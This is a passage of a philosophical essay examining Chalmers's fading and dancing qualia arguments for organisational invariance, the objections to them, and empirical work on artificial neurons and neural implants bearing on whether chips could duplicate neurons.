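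Others reject holism. Victor Lamme's theory of local recurrent processing implies that activity within a region at the back of the brain can produce visual experience on its own, and Block holds a similar view. If they are right, replacing the visual neurons would remove visual experience and nothing else, and Mogensen's reply would fail. But this local activity need not be available for a person to report. On Lamme's theory, healthy people may have experiences they cannot introspect, which makes it much less odd for Joe to be wrong about his. Mogensen concludes that Chalmers's argument fails either way, because if Chalmers accepts holism he has to face the reply from vagueness, and if he rejects it for Lamme's reasons he undermines his own premise about introspection.

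Chalmers may have a reply. Geoff Lee argued against holism in 2014 without relying on a local theory, and he thinks holism could be false even if the global workspace theory is true. Someone persuaded by Lee could give up holism and still trust introspection, and the fading qualia argument would keep most of its force. Mogensen thinks his own version of holism is weak enough to escape Lee's objections, but he does not argue this in depth.

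## Switching between a neural circuit and a chip: the dancing qualia argument

The fading qualia argument does not rule out that Robot sees the red uniforms the way Dave sees blue ones. Philosophers call this possibility inverted qualia, and Sydney Shoemaker (1982) and Terence Horgan (1984) both argued for it. Chalmers designed a second argument, the dancing qualia argument, to rule out inverted qualia.

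### Why the fading argument does not rule out inversion

Suppose that Robot sees blue where Dave sees red, and that Joe, halfway along the row, sees something in between, as if someone had turned the colour wheel part of the way round. When the qualia faded, Joe was wrong about nearly everything he experienced. Here he is right when he says that the uniforms are bright or that two shades differ, because they look that way to him. His word "red" goes with a different look from Dave's, but anyone who takes inverted qualia seriously has already accepted that about Robot, and Joe is only a milder case. The structure of experience stays the same all along the row, so no sane and attentive person in it is badly wrong about his own mind.

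### Ten stages and a switch

Chalmers therefore looks for two neighbours in the row whose colour experiences differ noticeably. He divides the path from Dave to Robot into ten stages, each of which replaces another tenth of the brain. Let *t* be the smallest difference in colour that a person would notice. If every stage changed the colour by less than *t*, the whole change would be less than 10*t*, and red differs from blue by much more than that. So at least one stage changes the colour noticeably. The argument works whichever stage this is, and whether the change within it is smooth or sudden.

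For simplicity, let it be the first stage. Dave's brain is all neurons, and his neighbour Bill has chips in one small region but is otherwise the same. They both look at an apple, which looks red to Dave and blue to Bill. (A smaller difference would do, as long as one person could notice it.)

Surgeons now build a copy of Bill's silicon circuit and install it in Dave's head as a backup. The neurons and the chips both receive signals from the rest of his brain, so their states develop in parallel, but a switch determines which of them sends signals back. While the neurons do so, the chips have no effect. When someone flips the switch, the chips take over, and Dave then differs from Bill only in having some idle neurons, which the surgeons could destroy. If the apple looks blue to Bill, it must now look blue to Dave. Flipping the switch back makes it look red again, so repeated flips make his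 experience "dance" between red and blue.

But Dave notices nothing, because the chips do what the neurons would have done and his functional organisation develops just as it would have if nobody had touched the switch. He doesn't react, his attention doesn't wander, and he forms no judgement that the apple has changed, even though he is looking straight at it. Chalmers grants that it is logically possible, though "only just", for Dave's experience to change without his noticing, but he finds it entirely implausible that this would happen under the actual laws of nature. A rational person who is paying attention should be able to notice so large a change. He concludes that the apple looks the same to Dave throughout, and therefore that Dave's and Bill's experiences never differed.

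The same switch can also be used to argue against absent qualia. If Robot experiences nothing, some two neighbours in the row leading to Robot must have noticeably different experiences, and switching between their circuits would turn Dave's experience from vivid to tepid and back without his noticing. This version requires Dave to stay conscious, because he could not notice a complete gap in his experience. Mogensen thinks his reply from vagueness still holds against this version, since he never claims that anyone in the row has faded qualia.

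Chalmers adds that surgeons could in principle carry out the experiment on him. He already knows he would report a constant shade of red, and he expects that the experience would leave him more convinced than ever. He thinks the evidence would be hard to dispute. That claim seems too strong, because someone who believes in dancing qualia predicts the same report. The argument has to rest on the principle that attentive people notice large changes in their experience, and the operation would not test that principle.

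### How much the switch can replace

If the switch replaced half of Dave's brain, flipping it might create a new person, and nobody would expect a new person to notice a change. Chalmers therefore keeps the circuit to about a tenth of the brain, though he thinks 20 or 25 per cent might be safe.

Using a smaller circuit also has a drawback. If each of four stages replaces a quarter of the brain, an inversion can go unnoticed only if it is smaller than 4*t*. With tenths the limit is 10*t*, and with twentieths it is 20*t*. Smaller circuits therefore make us more certain that Dave remains the same person, but they also allow a larger inversion to happen in unnoticeable steps. This trade-off matters less if colour experience depends mainly on one small area of the visual cortex, as Chalmers thinks it may, because replacing that area alone would then produce the whole inversion at once. The patient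 with the tumour had an operation of this kind, but her surgeons did not install a switch.

If experience depends on the whole brain, very mild inversions remain possible. There may be nine shades between a dark red and a slightly darker one, each too close to the next for anyone to tell them apart. Chalmers could accept differences this slight, but he thinks a world that allowed small inversions and no large ones would be odd.

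He concedes three other loopholes:

- **Unattended experience.** Colours at the edge of Dave's vision might change without his noticing. But they would presumably have to change back whenever he attended to them, so qualia would depend on organisation alone at the centre of attention and on something else outside it.
- **Speed.** Surgeons cannot fit a circuit from a much faster isomorph into Dave's brain and expect it to work. They could use a slowed-down copy, and then the only possibility left is that a change of speed inverts qualia by itself.
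- **History.** Someone born in the southern hemisphere might see green where a physically identical twin born in the north sees red. Flipping a switch cannot change where Dave was born, so the argument does not exclude this. But a person's past would have to affect his present experience without having left any trace in his brain.

None of these helps much to defend the view that silicon is the wrong material for consciousness. Someone who holds that view expects the difference in material to cause a large change at the centre of attention.

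### Whether one person has both experiences

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, agree that it would be very implausible for colours to dance before a man's eyes while he reported no change, but they deny that Chalmers has described such a man. In their version, a switch connects the rest of a man named Bob to either his own visual cortex or a silicon copy. They call the system with his own cortex CarboBob and the system with the copy SiliBob. Flipping the switch stops the reports from one system and starts reports from the other. SiliBob's experience differs from CarboBob's, so there is a change of experience, but it does not follow that either system has an experience of change. They accuse Chalmers of confusing the two, and suspect he was misled by picturing a viewer in the rest of the brain who watches the colours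 that each cortex supplies.

To make that picture less convincing, van Heuveln and colleagues imagine a switch that instantly creates a copy of Bob's whole brain in the other material and destroys the original. The new SiliBob would be exactly the same even if CarboBob had never existed, so he could not notice that the apple used to look red to someone. They argue that the same is true of the smaller switch.

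Chalmers has replied that the argument needs a single subject whose experiences change, and that he kept the circuit small to ensure this. If a tenth of the brain seems too much, he would accept 5 per cent or less. Van Heuveln and colleagues refuse to count subjects at all, because one can reasonably identify a person by his material or by his organisation, and either choice begs the question. But we don't ordinarily conclude that a different person has woken up after an operation on a small part of the brain. Chalmers seems to be right on this point, and we can learn little about replacing a small circuit from the case where the whole brain is replaced.

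The charge of equivocation also fails. Chalmers says that Dave's experience would change without Dave noticing, and he finds this combination absurd. He never infers that Dave would experience a change. Van Heuveln and colleagues argue at length that SiliBob would notice nothing, but Chalmers already accepts this. Their arguments weaken his case more as an explanation of *why* nobody would notice, because the explanation makes the failure to notice seem less absurd.

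### Remembering the apple

To notice that the apple has turned blue, Dave has to remember how it looked a moment ago and compare that with how it looks now. Van Heuveln and colleagues point out that the brain cannot store past qualia if, as Chalmers holds, experiences are not physical states. They suggest that remembering how something looked means reconstructing the experience, partly with the same mechanisms that first produced it. Those mechanisms are in the region that the switch replaces.

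Before the flip, the apple looks red to Dave, and he remembers it as red. After the flip, it looks blue. His chips supply both the present colour and the remembered one, so when he thinks back to how the apple looked a second ago, he remembers it as blue, which matches what he sees now. Flipping the switch back makes both colours red, so they match again.

This is a good objection to the argument as Chalmers first presented it. On this account, Dave doesn't overlook an obvious contrast, because he never experiences the two colours together. He is right about how the apple looks now and that this matches what he remembers. He is wrong only about how it looked before, and we already know that people can misremember.

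Hawthorne's *Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia* criticises a theory about how we refer to our own qualia, but a case in it also suggests how to repair the argument. Fred and Twin Fred are physical duplicates. Someone tells each of them that the colours on the right side of his visual field will change several times in the next five minutes without his knowing when. The informant is lying to Fred, who sees an expanse of red throughout, but Twin Fred's right side really does switch between red and blue. After four minutes each compares the two sides and hesitantly judges that they are the same. Fred is right, but Twin Fred is wrong because he has red on the left and blue on the right.

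Twin Fred compares two experiences that he is having at the same time, so he does not need to remember anything. Because he and Fred are physically identical, his case bears only on what is logically possible, and Hawthorne doubts that the case is even logically possible. But surgeons could produce something similar in Dave by attaching the switch only to the circuit that handles colour in the right half of his visual field. They flip the switch while he looks at a red wall. If silicon inverts qualia, he now experiences the wall as half red and half blue, with an edge down the middle. When they ask whether both halves look the same, Dave attends carefully to each and says that they do.

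The memory objection cannot explain this mistake, so an opponent needs a more general explanation. Suppose that people judge their own experience using a mechanism at the front of the brain that receives signals from the visual areas at the back. Dave is then bound to miss the change, because the switch alters how the wall looks to him but leaves those signals exactly as they were. Similarly, a brain in a vat would believe that it was looking at a wall if it were fed perfect imitations of the signals from its eyes.

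Experiments on change blindness give the opponent some further support. People can miss large changes in front of them, and some do not notice that they are talking to a different stranger after a brief interruption. But many of these failures depend on inattention, and people could notice the change on another occasion. Dave, by contrast, could look at his half-blue wall all day and never find the edge. Accepting dancing qualia means accepting an error that no amount of care could correct. That position is coherent, but change blindness supports it only weakly.

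### Circuits that drift apart

In the unpublished draft *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Nir Aides challenges the assumption that Dave could not notice anything. Aides supposes that chance plays a part in how brain states develop, so the neurons and the chips might receive the same signals and still end up in different states. Each circuit's output would be normal on its own, but switching between them might produce a sequence that neither could have produced alone.

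The draft compares this to running a program with a random element twice to make two slightly different videos. A viewer might be unable to tell them apart, yet see at once that something was wrong with a third video that alternated frames from the two. Aides admits that the visual noise we see with our eyes closed already seems rather like such a mixture and does not strike us as wrong, but thinks Chalmers has no right to rule out in principle that a person could notice the switching.

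The objection is right that giving both circuits the same inputs would not keep them in step if they behaved partly at random. Surgeons can easily fix this by setting the incoming circuit to the state of the outgoing one at the moment of the flip, as van Heuveln and colleagues assume they would, and the argument needs only one flip. Even if Dave did notice a flicker, the mismatch between the circuits' outputs would have caused it, and he would notice the same flicker when switched between two living circuits that both made the apple look red.

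### Whether our own colours are dancing

Chalmers gives another reason to keep the principle that attentive people notice large changes. The molecules in a brain constantly change position and make-up while the cells keep doing the same work. We would expect evolution to keep that work reliable, since survival depends on it. But a property that doesn't affect function doesn't affect survival either, so we have no reason to expect it to stay constant. If qualia depend on such properties, our own colours might be dancing now. We dismiss this possibility because we think we would notice, but anyone who accepts that Dave's colours could dance unnoticed can no longer give that reason.

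This argument works well against the view that any physical detail of the brain might affect how things look. It works less well against a biological naturalist who can name a property that survives the turnover. If redness belonged to glutamate, as in Allsop's example, replacing one glutamate molecule with another would not change the colour, but replacing it with a chip would. Chalmers says that function is the only principled place to draw the line, but a line between glutamate and silicon would be principled too if someone had a theory of why glutamate matters. Without such a theory, the biological naturalist has to admit that her confidence that her colours were steady this morning depends on a guess about what qualia are made of, because by her own account she could not have found out by looking carefully.

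### Chalmers's change of mind

In 1995 Chalmers considered the dancing qualia argument the more powerful of his two arguments, even against absent qualia. He thought an opponent might be willing to say that Joe is out of touch with his faded experience, but that it is far harder to accept that someone could miss a striking change as it happens. Mogensen, citing a 2010 footnote by Chalmers, reports that Chalmers now considers the fading qualia argument stronger, but does not give Chalmers's reason.

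The objections to the switch suggest one possible reason. Joe is wrong about his present experience, so his case does not depend on memory or on whether he is still the person he was a moment ago. The original case of Dave and the apple depends on both. The version with the half-blue wall avoids the problem about memory, but it still depends on the principle about noticing and on Dave being the same person before and after the flip.

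## Whether an artificial part can do everything a neuron does

Both of Chalmers's arguments assume that a chip can do everything a neuron does. The philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith, Rosa Cao and Ned Block doubt this. If a chip can do only some of what a neuron does, surgeons could not turn Dave into Robot while keeping his functional organisation the same. Joe would not be Dave's isomorph, and flipping the switch would change more than the material of the circuit.

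### Two ways for biology to matter

Godfrey-Smith argues in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016) that a chip would not do the same work as a neuron. Biological naturalists, by contrast, often seem to be saying that a chip could do all the same work and still be made of the wrong material, and their critics ask why the material should matter. Godfrey-Smith presents his view as a kind of functionalism in which the fine details of what a living system does matter more than functionalists usually suppose. He thinks a robot could really perceive, learn and remember in the ordinary broad sense of those words, but it would do so differently from a person, and he sees no reason to expect its experience to be like a person's.

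Godfrey-Smith thinks a computer can share only the coarser functions of a brain, partly because of how cells work. Water molecules hit each large molecule in a cell trillions of times a second, and the cell functions by biasing this random motion in useful directions. The processes that carry information in a neuron are closely connected with the ones that keep it alive, whereas a computer can process information without having to keep itself alive.

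Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that a function limits what can perform it, and that the brain performs so many entangled functions that very few materials may be suitable. She uses the brain's colour to illustrate this. Nothing the brain does depends on its being greyish pink, but there is probably no set of materials that together look green and also do everything that brain tissue does. If so, the laws of nature rule out a green functional duplicate of the brain.

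Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, contrasts Cao, who thinks biology matters because nothing else could perform the function, with Block, who thinks it contributes something to consciousness besides its function. Block has also doubted that chips could perform the function. In a reply to the philosopher Michael Tye, he mentioned transmitters that seep slowly into the fluid between cells, and gap junctions, which are direct openings through which many kinds of molecule pass from one neuron to another. He thought it might be impossible to imitate all this in real time in a small space. But he then granted for the sake of argument that someone could do it, so his view does not depend on its being impossible.

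In a January 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block said that he cares about mechanisms, not materials. Neurons use potassium, calcium and chloride ions, but a system with other ions might work similarly. He suggested that the mechanism that matters may be the conversion of electrical signals into chemical ones and back. He pointed out that comb jellies, which at one stage seem to have had a purely electrical nervous system, did not give rise to more complex animals.

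Block called this a speculation, and the evidence for it is thin. Chemical synapses may have helped animals to learn because they are easy to modify, but a chip could perhaps learn in some other way. *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog reply to Block, asks why one mechanism would be crucial if another could play the same part in the brain's workings. Cao and Godfrey-Smith can answer this more easily, because they deny that another mechanism could play the same part.

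### What neurons do besides firing

In the three-cell circuit, C only had to fire when A and B had both fired one step earlier. Real neurons do much more. Pober and Schwitzgebel collect the critics' main examples in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, and some would be harder for an engineer to reproduce than others.

Timing is probably the easiest to copy, because electronic circuits are much faster than neurons and engineers can easily add a delay. In the brain, a signal takes longer to arrive along a longer nerve fibre. At half a metre per second, a plausible speed for a thin fibre in the cortex, five extra millimetres delay a signal by ten milliseconds, which is one whole step in the circuit of three cells. If B's fibre were that much longer than A's, C would not fire even when A and B fired together. Timing also affects learning, because a connection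 tends to grow stronger when its signal arrives just before the receiving cell fires and weaker when it arrives just after.

Ion channels are harder to replicate. These pores let charged atoms through the cell's membrane, and a neuron has tens of thousands of them, which respond differently to different chemicals. Suppose the patient with the chip in her colour area drinks several glasses of wine. Alcohol acts on some of these channels, so it changes how her living neurons fire, but it doesn't affect the chip. She is then disposed to behave a little differently from how she would have without the operation, so strictly speaking the chip has not preserved her functional organisation. Her surgeons could add an alcohol sensor, but they would also need to allow for every hormone, anaesthetic and other drug that would have affected the missing cells.

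Some signals do not use synapses. Nitric oxide is a gas that passes through cell membranes and acts on structures inside nearby cells, whether or not those cells have a synapse with its source. A chip that copied only synaptic signals would leave it out. To include it, the chip would have to measure the gas around it and release the right amounts for the rest of the patient's life. Living cells can make more of the gas from raw materials in the blood, but the chip would need a stored supply or a way to make its own.

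Neurons are affected by how much blood reaches them and by the chemicals it carries, and they also affect blood flow. When a group of neurons becomes active, nearby vessels widen, which is why brain scanners can use blood flow to find active regions. An electric chip needs no oxygen, but it would still have to affect the vessels as the replaced neurons did, or the surviving neurons nearby would get a different blood supply.

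Neurons also depend on glial cells. Astrocytes, a common type, help regulate synapses. Cao cites research in which astrocytes directly controlled fruit flies' startle responses and their movement towards chemicals. Chalmers has his surgeons replace glia too if necessary, but this greatly increases the number of parts they have to copy.

Finally, neurons can change inside without firing. A signal might alter the number of receptors at a synapse, or which genes the cell uses, and have no visible effect until hours later. Cao suggests counting these internal changes among a neuron's outputs, since they affect how it will respond to later inputs. The table for C needed only four rows when C's past made no difference. If C also keeps a record with ten possible levels, such as how sensitive it has become to A, the table needs 40 rows. With six such records it needs four million, and each row must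 also give the new level of every record. A chip could calculate each row when needed instead of storing the whole table, but engineers would have to find out the rules.

Computers are poor models for this kind of change. Godfrey-Smith points out that engineers try to keep a computer's parts from changing with use, whereas a neuron does not respond to the same stimulus in quite the same way twice.

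Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, also discusses the large electrical rhythms that scalp electrodes can detect. These come partly from ion movements too weak to make a neuron fire, so a record of every spike in the brain would not fully describe them. He describes experiments in which Bruno van Swinderen's laboratory showed fruit flies a large object and a small one, flickering at different rates. When a fly attends to an object, that object's flicker rate shows up in the fly's brain activity. Flies usually prefer the larger object, but when the researchers activated a reward circuit in the flies' brains to make the smaller one more attractive, the flies became more likely to attend to it. The smaller object's flicker also synchronized with one of the brain's own rhythms, at 20 to 30 cycles a second.

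These experiments connect the rhythms with attention. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that the combination of rhythms and synaptic signals is central to experience. If he is right, a chip would have to contribute to the rhythms as well as send the right spikes.

Much of this chemistry is a problem only where chips meet living cells. Two chips could signal to each other how much nitric oxide there would have been, without releasing any. An all-silicon brain might therefore be easier to build than a half-silicon one. This is a difficulty for Chalmers's fading qualia argument, which depends on Joe, whose partly silicon brain has the most places where chips and cells must exchange chemicals.

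### How large a network one neuron takes

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured part of the difficulty in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). They used a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal cell, one of the main types of neuron in the rat cortex. They fed the model random signals at more than a thousand synapses and recorded its responses. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict those responses from the input, one millisecond at a time.

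Networks needed five to eight layers to do this accurately. One successful network used seven layers of 128 units, 896 in total, to imitate one neuron. Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, channels that open fully only when transmitter arrives and the membrane's voltage has already risen. The effect of a signal at a synapse with these receptors therefore depends on what has just happened nearby on the same branch. When the researchers removed the receptors from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to imitate it.

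The size of the network also depends on its design. The earlier networks had millions of adjustable numbers. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Aaron Spieler and colleagues (2023) designed an artificial unit with internal memories that fade slowly, as many quantities in a real neuron do. It matched the same cell model with fewer than ten thousand adjustable numbers. The earlier networks were badly suited to the task, so their size made one neuron look harder to imitate than it was.

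Both teams copied a computer model that left out glia, nitric oxide, blood flow and learning. Their figures therefore measure only how hard it is to imitate the neuron's fast electrical behaviour, and that now looks manageable.

Copying a neuron molecule by molecule would be much harder. Cao notes that simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing. A computer might in principle be able to simulate a whole neuron this way, but she argues that the time and space required could make this physically impossible. Her argument depends on how much molecular detail matters. If a thousand receptors affect the cell only through their total current, an engineer can calculate the total without simulating each receptor. Some molecular processes surely allow this kind of shortcut, but nobody has shown that all of them do.

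### Electronic neurons in the laboratory

Biologists have connected an artificial neuron to living ones, though not in a human brain. In *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms* (2000), Attila Szűcs and colleagues used a network of about 14 neurons that drives rhythmic movements in a lobster's stomach. They built an analogue electronic circuit that fired in bursts like those of the lobster's cells, and wired it to living cells through an adjustable artificial connection so that the circuit and the cells could affect each other.

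Some of the living cells had lost their normal rhythm because the researchers had isolated them from the rest of the circuit. Connecting the electronic neuron brought the rhythm back. This worked even when the electronic neuron fired irregularly on its own, but the result depended on the strength and sign of the connection.

The experiment shows that a simple device can take part in a living circuit and restore its function. The device was far from a functional isomorph of a lobster neuron. It reproduced a pattern of firing and exchanged electric current with its neighbours, but it released no transmitters and did not respond to the many chemicals that adjust the real circuit. The researchers were also looking for a healthy rhythm, a much looser standard than doing exactly what the missing cell would have done.

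Kamal Abu-Hassan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal solid state neurons*, tried to match particular cells more closely. They injected current into rat neurons and recorded how each cell's voltage changed. Some of the neurons came from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and others help to control breathing. The researchers used the recordings to estimate the properties of each cell's ion channels, then set up analogue circuits with the same properties. The circuits responded almost identically to the cells across a wide range of injected currents. But injected current is a much simpler input than the signals from thousands of synapses, and the circuits did not replace neurons in a living brain.

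Each circuit used about 140 nanowatts, which is very little for electronics. But 86 billion of them, roughly the number of neurons in a human brain, would use about 12 kilowatts, while the brain runs on about 20 watts. That much power would quickly overheat the head. *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism (2022)* argues more generally that energy costs limit which materials could support a mind. Engineers may reduce the power needed, so the 12-kilowatt figure reflects the limits of present circuits more than limits set by the laws of nature.

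### Implants in human patients

Surgeons have implanted electronic parts in the ears, eyes and brains of many people. Most of these implants make up for cells that have died or no longer receive signals. Their designers aim to restore a useful ability, which need not involve copying what the cells did.

The cochlear implant is the most successful neural prosthesis, and surgeons had fitted about a million by 2022. It stimulates the auditory nerve directly, replacing the inner ear's hair cells, which turn vibration into nerve signals. A healthy ear has about 3,500 inner hair cells, whereas an implant usually has between 12 and 22 electrodes. New users often say that voices sound robotic or like cartoon characters. Over the following months, many learn to understand speech well in quiet places, though music and noisy rooms usually remain difficult.

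People with an implant in one deaf ear can compare its sound with normal hearing in the other. Michael Dorman and colleagues asked such listeners to match the implant's sound with altered speech played to the healthy ear. This resembles Dave's comparison of the two halves of a red wall. But unlike Dave's chips, the implant sends different signals from those the missing cells would have sent, so everyone should expect the listener to notice a difference.

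Retinal implants now help some people read. In *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (2025), Frank Holz and colleagues describe treating 38 people who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. Surgeons placed a chip two millimetres wide under the retina, where the light-sensitive cells had died. A camera on a pair of glasses sends the image to the chip as infrared light, and the chip's 378 pixels convert it into currents that stimulate surviving cells. Of the 32 people examined a year later, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart, and 27 said they used the device at home to read words or numbers.

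The implant restores a valuable ability, but the new vision has no colour, and users rely on the glasses to magnify text. A healthy retina has more than 100 million light-sensitive cells, and the implant does only a small part of the work of those that died.

An implant in the visual cortex bypasses the eye. *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array inserted in human occipital cortex* (2021), by Eduardo Fernández and colleagues, describes a 57-year-old woman who had been blind for 16 years. For six months she had 96 electrodes in her visual cortex, and stimulating them made her see points of light. When the researchers stimulated several together, she could recognise some letters and the edges of objects. A team in Chicago began testing a wireless system with 400 electrodes in 2022.

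These implants are in the same part of the brain as the imaginary patient's chip, but they leave the visual cortex in place and give it signals that would normally come from the eyes. They show that artificial signals can produce visual experience in living cortex, which nearly everyone on both sides already accepts.

Hippocampal implants come closest to Chalmers's chip, because they read signals from one group of neurons and calculate what another group should do. Theodore Berger and colleagues tested this on rats in *A cortical neural prosthesis for restoring and enhancing memory* (2011). They recorded from two connected areas of the hippocampus while the rats remembered which of two levers they had pressed, and built a mathematical model that predicted the second area's activity from the first's. They then disrupted the rats' memory with a drug. When they stimulated the second area with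 the pattern the model predicted, the rats' memory improved.

In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018), Robert Hampson and colleagues used a similar model in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. Stimulation with patterns based on the patients' own brain activity improved their performance on memory tests by around 35 per cent. In a 2024 study of 14 patients, Brent Roeder, Hampson and others instead used a fixed pattern for each category of picture, such as animals or buildings. Stimulation changed memory noticeably in about 22 per cent of cases, sometimes for the worse.

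In these studies each patient's hippocampus stayed in place, and the model used spikes from only a small sample of its neurons. The researchers tested what people remembered and did not ask in detail how remembering felt. So even these studies did not replace a working part of a human brain with an artificial part that does all the same work. When users of these devices say that sounds or sights differ from before, this is not evidence against organisational invariance, because the devices changed the users' functional organisation.

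### How close a match has to be

Godfrey-Smith thinks it makes no sense to ask for a perfect functional duplicate made of different material. If the patient's chip sends a signal one millisecond late, or she lifts her arm a millimetre higher than she otherwise would have, then her brain or body has done something different, even if the difference hardly matters. Two systems can be more or less alike in function, but no exact amount of timing error separates "the same" from "different". Chalmers asks for enough detail to determine a person's behavioural dispositions, but one can describe those in more or less detail too.

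When Godfrey-Smith presented this view, Chalmers replied with a point from his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*. Brains are noisy, so a living neuron does not behave exactly the same way every time. If a neuron takes anywhere from 8 to 12 milliseconds to fire after a given input, a chip that always takes between 8 and 12 milliseconds does as well. The chip may sometimes take 9 milliseconds when the neuron would have taken 11, but the neuron could just as easily have taken 9.

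Godfrey-Smith answers that this compares only single operations. Neurons change as they work, so a small difference today alters how the brain responds tomorrow, and the effects build up. This is true, but the effects of noise in a living brain build up too. Dave could have had many slightly different futures depending on how his neurons happened to fire, and he would have been conscious in all of them. The differences matter only if the chips take him outside that range. Chips that copied his neurons' present behaviour but never learned would eventually take him outside it. Chalmers's reply therefore sets engineers a reasonable but demanding standard, since they must copy how a neuron changes as well as what it does now.

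Some circuits seem to tolerate quite large differences in their parts. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of the lobster's stomach circuit, giving the cells and synapses different properties. Hundreds of thousands of versions produced a realistic rhythm, although their settings varied widely. In humans, coffee blocks receptors for adenosine, a chemical that affects neurons throughout the brain, yet tomatoes look as red after a cup as before. But the lobster models all had simulated ion channels and synapses, and coffee drinkers still have living neurons. Neither case shows that we could leave out a whole mechanism, such as nitric oxide or the brain's rhythms.

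*Is the mind a program?* proposes a test for whether a simplified description of the brain leaves out too much. The description must be simple enough for a computer to run, yet complete enough that we can predict each brain state it describes from the one before. A description of firing alone would fail if we sometimes needed to know about the chemistry to predict which neurons will fire. The test is useful, but it cannot require perfect prediction. If it did, even a description of a laptop's program would fail, because it doesn't include the temperature of the room, and a hot room can make the laptop crash.

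A looser match may also be enough for the fading qualia argument. Godfrey-Smith argues that Dave's behaviour will drift from what it would have been as surgeons replace his neurons, so we need not conclude that his experience stays the same. But suppose the drift is small, and Joe only speaks a few milliseconds late and gestures a little differently. If his experience has faded, he is still badly wrong about it, so Chalmers's puzzle remains even though Joe is no longer a perfect isomorph. The objection succeeds only if the differences are large enough to change what Joe believes about his experience or to damage his reasoning.

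Whether they would be that large is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on how much of the brain the surgeons replace. Cao doubts that artificial parts could copy the whole collection of functions in a person's everyday mental life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about copying very specific abilities under restricted conditions, because far fewer functional properties then matter. The patient's chip might therefore sort colours well in a clinic but behave differently from living tissue when the patient is drunk, feverish or learning to paint. That difference would not by itself show that qualia were missing, since a chip that left out the effects of nitric oxide would behave differently whichever theory of qualia is true.

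Pelczar would require much less than Chalmers does. He argues that only the relation between the signals entering and leaving the whole brain matters, and that the wiring in between can be completely different. If he is right, engineers would not need to copy any individual neuron. They would still face the problem of learning, because they would have to reproduce how the whole brain's responses change with experience.

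### If silicon cannot do the job

In 1995, Chalmers considered the possibility that silicon could not perform even a single neuron's function, perhaps because no computation could reproduce it. He replied that this would not affect the principle of organisational invariance, because the principle is conditional and implies nothing about silicon if silicon cannot produce a functional isomorph. Cao agrees that her case is compatible with the principle.

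This reply is correct, but it makes the principle much less interesting. If only living neurons can do everything that neurons do, Chalmers and a biological naturalist will agree about every brain that anyone could build, though they will still disagree about why living neurons matter. But the principle would no longer give anyone a reason to expect experience in a machine, which is mostly why people cite the replacement arguments.

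Chalmers has a better reply to a more limited version of the objection, which says that chips fail only for a technical reason, such as lack of space. Space is a serious practical problem, since the MICrONS project, which mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex in 2025, found about 84,000 neurons and half a billion synapses there. But Chalmers points out that gradual replacement is surely possible between some systems, even if not between human neurons and silicon chips. He thinks it would be arbitrary to hold that organisation fixes experience in those systems and in no others.

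A critic might answer that the only workable replacements would be very like neurons. Surgeons might succeed with cells that use slightly different ions, for example, and the argument would then show that consciousness does not need exactly our chemistry. Godfrey-Smith could accept that, because he does not claim that the particular molecules must stay the same. He allows that an artificial system could have the right functions if it reproduced living activity, but he expects such a system to come from work quite different from present computing and robotics.

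### Consciousness without a copy of a human brain

Pober and Schwitzgebel agree with Godfrey-Smith, Cao and Block that an exact copy of a neuron's functions probably requires another biological neuron, and they accept that humanlike consciousness may depend on functions of this kind. But they argue that we can't conclude anything about consciousness unlike ours from the failure of the replacement argument. An octopus-like animal on another planet, for example, might have a very different body chemistry and a very different kind of experience.

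They call a property substrate flexible to the extent that different materials can support it. A cup can be glass or ceramic but not air, so being a cup is flexible within limits. Their argument that consciousness is also flexible has three premises:

- The universe contains, at some time in its history, at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species.
- These species differ substantially in what they are made of.
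- Some of the species with different substrates are conscious.

They use "behaviourally sophisticated" to mean capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, which leaves open whether the species is conscious. For the first premise, they cite a survey whose median scientific estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy at some point in the galaxy's lifetime. They assume only one for every billion galaxies, which still gives a thousand among the roughly one trillion galaxies in the observable universe.

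The second premise relies on chemistry. Life on Earth builds its proteins from a standard set of 20 amino acids, but many other sets might work as well. In sulphuric acid, found in the clouds of Venus, living things might use silicon where life on Earth uses oxygen or nitrogen. Pober and Schwitzgebel report that life with silicon as its main backbone is almost certainly impossible, so their alternative organisms still have carbon chains. They see no reason to think that only our chemistry allows cells to send fast signals and change with experience.

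The third premise is the most controversial. It rests on what they call the Copernican principle of consciousness, that we should not assume without evidence that we are privileged among behaviourally sophisticated beings. If only 2 per cent of behaviourally sophisticated species were conscious, they argue, we would be strikingly lucky to be among them. They suppose instead that at least 20 per cent are, or 200 species out of a thousand. It would then be surprising if all 200 shared our chemistry.

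The appeal to luck is weaker than it looks, because only conscious beings can wonder whether they were lucky to be conscious, however rare consciousness is. Pober and Schwitzgebel have another argument that avoids this problem. They think a division between conscious and unconscious species should go along with some important difference in what the species can do, and they see no reason to expect such a difference between species with our chemistry and species without it. A biological naturalist like Block will reject the first of these claims, because he thinks mechanisms might matter to experience even where they make no difference to behaviour.

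Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about computers. Pober thinks we should assume that present chips cannot support consciousness until someone gives us a reason to think otherwise. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept that other substrates can support consciousness, it is hard to justify excluding silicon chips in particular, provided they can support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour.

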